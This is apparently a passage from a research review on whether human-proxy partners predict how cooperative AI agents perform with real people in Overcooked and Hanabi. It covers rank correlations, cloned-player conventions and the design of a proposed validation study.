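Comparing scores across papers can show whether proxies and people agree about more than three kinds of agent. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) collects published Overcooked scores and converts them all to games of 400 timesteps. Five earlier methods have scores with both a human proxy and people, and all five train an agent with a varied group of simulated partners.

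| Method | With a human proxy | With people | Rank with proxy | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 157 | 119 | 1 | 3 |
| HiPT | 134 | 131 | 2 | 2 |
| PECAN | 105 | 134 | 3 | 1 |
| MEP | 98 | 98 | 4 | 4 |
| TrajeDi | 76 | 87 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n methods without ties, it is

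ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. FCP and PECAN each move by two places and the others do not move, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6.

Five methods are too few to establish a correlation of 0.6. Randomly shuffling the human ranks would give a correlation at least that high in 21 of the 120 possible orders, or 17.5% of the time. The correlation also depends heavily on the two weakest methods, MEP and TrajeDi, and leaving out either one reduces it to 0.2. With people, the top three methods ranked in the reverse of their order with the proxies, so a developer choosing among them by proxy score would have picked the one of the three that did worst with people.

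That reversal is weak evidence too, because the scores come from different studies. FCP scored 38 points less with people than with a proxy, and PECAN scored 29 more. This could be because one team's proxy or participants played better than the other's. Only MEP and TrajeDi have scores from the same paper, and MEP scored higher there with both the proxy and people.

The term "human proxy" also covers programs that behave quite differently. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained theirs on the 2019 recordings and improved its performance by deleting the timesteps in which both players stood still and giving rare actions more weight in the loss. As an invented example, suppose that waiting makes up 60% of all recorded actions and interacting 5%, and that in a certain situation people waited seven times and interacted three times. An ordinary clone would learn to interact 30% of the time in that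 situation. With each action weighted by the inverse of its frequency, the totals become 7/0.6 for waiting and 3/0.05 for interacting, so the clone would learn to interact 84% of the time. The more active clone is a better teammate but predicts what people do less accurately.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues add their own method to the table, where it scores 157 points with the proxy and 165 with people. Including it raises the rank correlation to about 0.7. The method ties with FCP for first place when paired with the proxy but leads FCP by 46 points when paired with people. The researchers describe the table as a comparison of whole systems, because the methods differ in many other design choices, and the table was not meant to validate human proxies.

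### The same agents with simulated partners and people

Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also ran their own experiments on an agent with two parts, one that chooses the next subtask, such as fetching a dish, and one that carries it out. They compared it with ordinary agents trained with either a clone or a population of self-play partners.

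In simulation, each agent's score was its average with three partners, namely a self-play agent from outside the training population, a human proxy and an agent that acts at random. In the human study, each participant played an 80-second game with each agent of a pair in every kitchen. After exclusions, 47 people compared the clone-trained agents and 24 compared the population-trained ones. The table shows how many points the two-part design added in simulation and whether it was significantly better with people.

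| Layout | Gain in simulation: clone-trained | Gain in simulation: population-trained | Significantly better with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 78 | 83 | Yes |
| Coordination Ring | 54 | 9 | No |
| Counter Circuit | 74 | 26 | Yes |
| Cramped Room | 35 | 2 | No |
| Forced Coordination | 5 | 2 | Yes |

The two-part design did better overall with both simulated partners and people, but the two sets of results were less consistent about which kitchens it helped in. Forced Coordination had some of the smallest gains in simulation but a significant gain with people. The random partner may be part of the reason, since no agent can score in that kitchen unless its partner does some of the work, and a random partner would therefore lower all the simulated averages there. In Coordination Ring, the clone-trained agent gained 54 points in simulation but had no significant advantage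 with people. The researchers point out that the ordinary agents were already close to the best score of two people in that kitchen and in Cramped Room, which left less room for improvement.

People also judged agents by more than the score. Participants gave the clone-trained agents better ratings than the population-trained agents on every question, even though the clone-trained agents generally scored lower. The comparison is rough because different people rated the two groups of agents, but a validation reward cannot measure this kind of preference.

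Zhang and colleagues tested more methods at once. Their 73 participants played with six kinds of agent in random order, and the researchers assigned each participant to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. For every game, they drew one of eight separately trained agents, so the results did not depend on a single training run. Their own method, which varies both partners and kitchens during training, had the highest average score with both the human proxies and people. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

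The agreement is encouraging but limited. Two unrelated rankings of six methods would still agree on the winner one time in six. The scores with proxies are averaged over five kitchens, but the scores with people cover only two of them. The human study also left out ordinary self-play agents, whose scores with people would have been the best test of whether clones underrate them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the agent's internal activity whether its AI partner came from early, middle or late in training. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the people it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The relationship was weak, but it suggests that half-trained and fully trained AI partners differ in some of the ways that beginners and experienced players do.

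An agent can outscore its rivals with every kind of partner but lead by more with some than with others. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that people do not always pursue the game's reward. In one of its kitchens, a team can make onion or tomato soup, and onion soup takes fewer moves. Agents trained with ordinary self-play partners learned to cook only onions. When a person preferred tomatoes, the agent added onions to the same pot and spoiled the soup. Yu and colleagues therefore trained their agent with partners that had such hidden preferences. It scored higher than the comparison methods whether its partner was a clone, a hand-written script or a person, and people found it the most helpful. But its lead was larger with the scripts, which were designed to have strong preferences, than with the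 clones. A clone that blends many players will seldom insist on tomatoes, so an agent's score with clones barely reflects how well it copes with someone who does.

Two of the 2026 papers also report tests with both human proxies and real people. Kang and colleagues ran both in Overcooked and report strong results with people. Yang, Jeong and colleagues used three games where the partner is often out of view, and their method had the highest average score with simulated partners. They also tested people in one of those games and say the results support the simulated ones.

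In each of these papers, the method that does well with both proxies and people is the paper's own. Good proxies would produce this pattern, but so would the way research is published. A team whose method won with a proxy and lost with people would probably revise the method or leave out the human study. Published results therefore overstate how often proxy results match human results, by an unknown amount.

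### Which Hanabi conventions survive cloning

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examines the play within Hanabi games, rather than comparing final scores, to find out which conventions people use and whether a clone learns them.

Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the exact probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap for a group of plays is

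gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

Suppose no red card has been played yet and a hint has told a player only that a card is red. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, and only a 1 can be played successfully. Ignoring the cards visible elsewhere, playing the card should fail 70% of the time. If players who play such cards fail only 5% of the time, the gap is 65 percentage points. They must be getting information that the hint did not state, for example because their partners give such hints only for playable cards. A positive gap does not prove that the players had agreed on anything, since a partner who tends to hint at useful cards would also produce one.

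In 425 games from hanab.live, people had an average gap of 26.2 points. Fukushima and Puphal compared these players with agents trained by different levels of off-belief learning. Level 1 agents learn to take hints literally, and agents at each later level assume that earlier moves came from the level below. The agents' gap was 1.6 points at level 1 and 21.7 at level 5.

People and level-5 agents were similar in the most common situations. They differed most when a hint about one card led the player to play a different card. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. In the clearest cases, where the player had received no hint about the card they played, the plays should have failed 69.6% of the time but failed only 5.7%. This fits the finesse, a technique from the H-group conventions in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play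 another from an agreed position in the hand.

The researchers then trained their own clone on 1,700 of the human games released for the Hanabi challenge. They did not test the proxies on the challenge's server. Their clone was far weaker and lost every game it played with a copy of itself, so they paired it with a level-5 agent for 500 games and counted only the clone's plays.

The clone learned the most common convention. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint about that card, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly above the level-5 agent's 56.8. The rarer conventions disappeared:

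| Situation | Share of plays in the released games | Gap: people on hanab.live | Gap: people in the released games | Gap: clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint about a different card | 1.08% | 61.3 | 48.9 | −5.7 |
| Number hint about a different card | 0.81% | 41.1 | 39.9 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, no hint about it | 1.1% | 48.8 | 37.2 | −32.0 |
| Older card, no hint about it | 0.7% | 43.2 | 35.3 | −17.6 |

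The situations overlap, because a hint about one card often leads someone to play a card that has had no hint. The people in the released games are the fairest comparison for the clone, since it learned from those games. With a colour hint about a different card, the 95% interval for the clone's gap runs from −21.6 to 12.9, well below either human figure. A negative gap means that the clone's plays failed more often than the literal information predicted. The clone had learned that people sometimes play a card that has had no hint, but it had not learned when they do so.

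Fukushima and Puphal attribute the difference to how often each situation occurs. The games averaged 23.45 points, and each point requires a successful play, so 1,700 games contain at least 40,000 plays. About 12,600 of them came straight after a colour hint about the card, but only about 430 came after a colour hint about a different card. As a control, they trained a clone of the level-5 agent in the same way, and it kept most of the agent's pattern of gaps. The correlation between the two patterns rose from 0.84 with 1,858 training games to 0.97 with 20,000.

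The choice of partner is another possible cause. A finesse works only if the partner who gives the hint intends one, and level-5 agents rarely do. If the human clone had learned to respond to finesses, it would sometimes have seen one where the level-5 agent intended none, and its plays would have failed, as a person's might have. The control does not rule this out, because the clone of the level-5 agent played with a partner that shared its conventions. Pairing the human clone with people, or with a strong proxy trained on the full dataset, would separate the clone's failures to learn from failures caused by a partner that did not understand its conventions.

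Dizdarević and colleagues trained their two-player proxies on nearly 60 times as many games. If indirect colour hints are equally common in those games, the proxies' data contain about 25,000 examples, so the proxies may well have learned the convention. But the checks that Dizdarević and colleagues ran would not have revealed a failure to learn it. About a third of moves are plays, and about 1% of plays follow an indirect colour hint, so these plays make up roughly 0.4% of moves. A proxy that got all of them wrong would lose less than half a percentage point of prediction accuracy, even though the situation arises about once every four games.

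It is also unclear how much a missing convention would change an agent's score. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from making certain kinds of play and measured how much their scores fell. Blocking the kind that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points a game, but blocking equally frequent plays at random lowered it by 0.27, so the convention itself added little. The agents often conveyed the same information in another way. Blocking the top eight kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the total of the eight separate drops. The researchers could not run this experiment on indirect hints because the agents used too few of them.

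### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies set out to measure how well a proxy ranks agents. A study that did would need many more agents than usual. A standard approximation gives these 95% intervals for an observed correlation of 0.8:

| Number of agents | Approximate interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 |

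The agents tested with people should include some that did badly with the proxy. Teams usually test with a proxy first and then test only the best agents with people, so they never find out whether people would have liked an agent that was ruled out. The set should also contain both clone-trained agents and agents trained without human data. If the clone-trained agents did better relative to the others with the proxy than with people, this would be direct evidence that testing with clones favours agents trained with clones.

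To test this agreement, researchers would have every agent play in the same kitchens, at the same speed and for the same time, with people and with several partner models. They could then compare how well a clone, a theory-of-mind planner and a set of scripts each predict the agents' ranking with people. They would have to fix the agents and the partner models before the human games began, and recruit people who had not contributed to the recordings.

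Noise in the human scores limits the correlation that even a perfect proxy could reach. Suppose the agents' true average scores with people have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each agent's scores in single games have a standard deviation of 40. With 16 games per agent, each average has a standard error of 10 points, so the highest expected correlation is √[20²/(20² + 10²)], or 0.89. Researchers can estimate this limit by randomly splitting the participants into two groups and checking how well one group's ranking of the agents predicts the other's.

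Comparing the scores with results from real people is feasible for one kitchen. Testing 20 agents in 16 games each takes 320 games, which 54 people could cover by playing six games each. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play six games each. Covering all five original kitchens would take about 270 people.

Some participants should play several games in a row with the same agent. Researchers could use the first games to rank agents by how well they play with strangers, and the later games to test whether people learn to work with self-play agents, as Carroll and colleagues suspect. They should set the rules for excluding uncooperative players in advance and publish the results with and without those players.

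Researchers could use the same recordings to answer the other two questions. They could give each partner model the situations people faced with each agent, measure how well it predicted people's moves, and compare its habits with theirs. They could then check whether the models that predict people best also rank agents most accurately. Developers have to assume this when they choose a proxy by its prediction accuracy.
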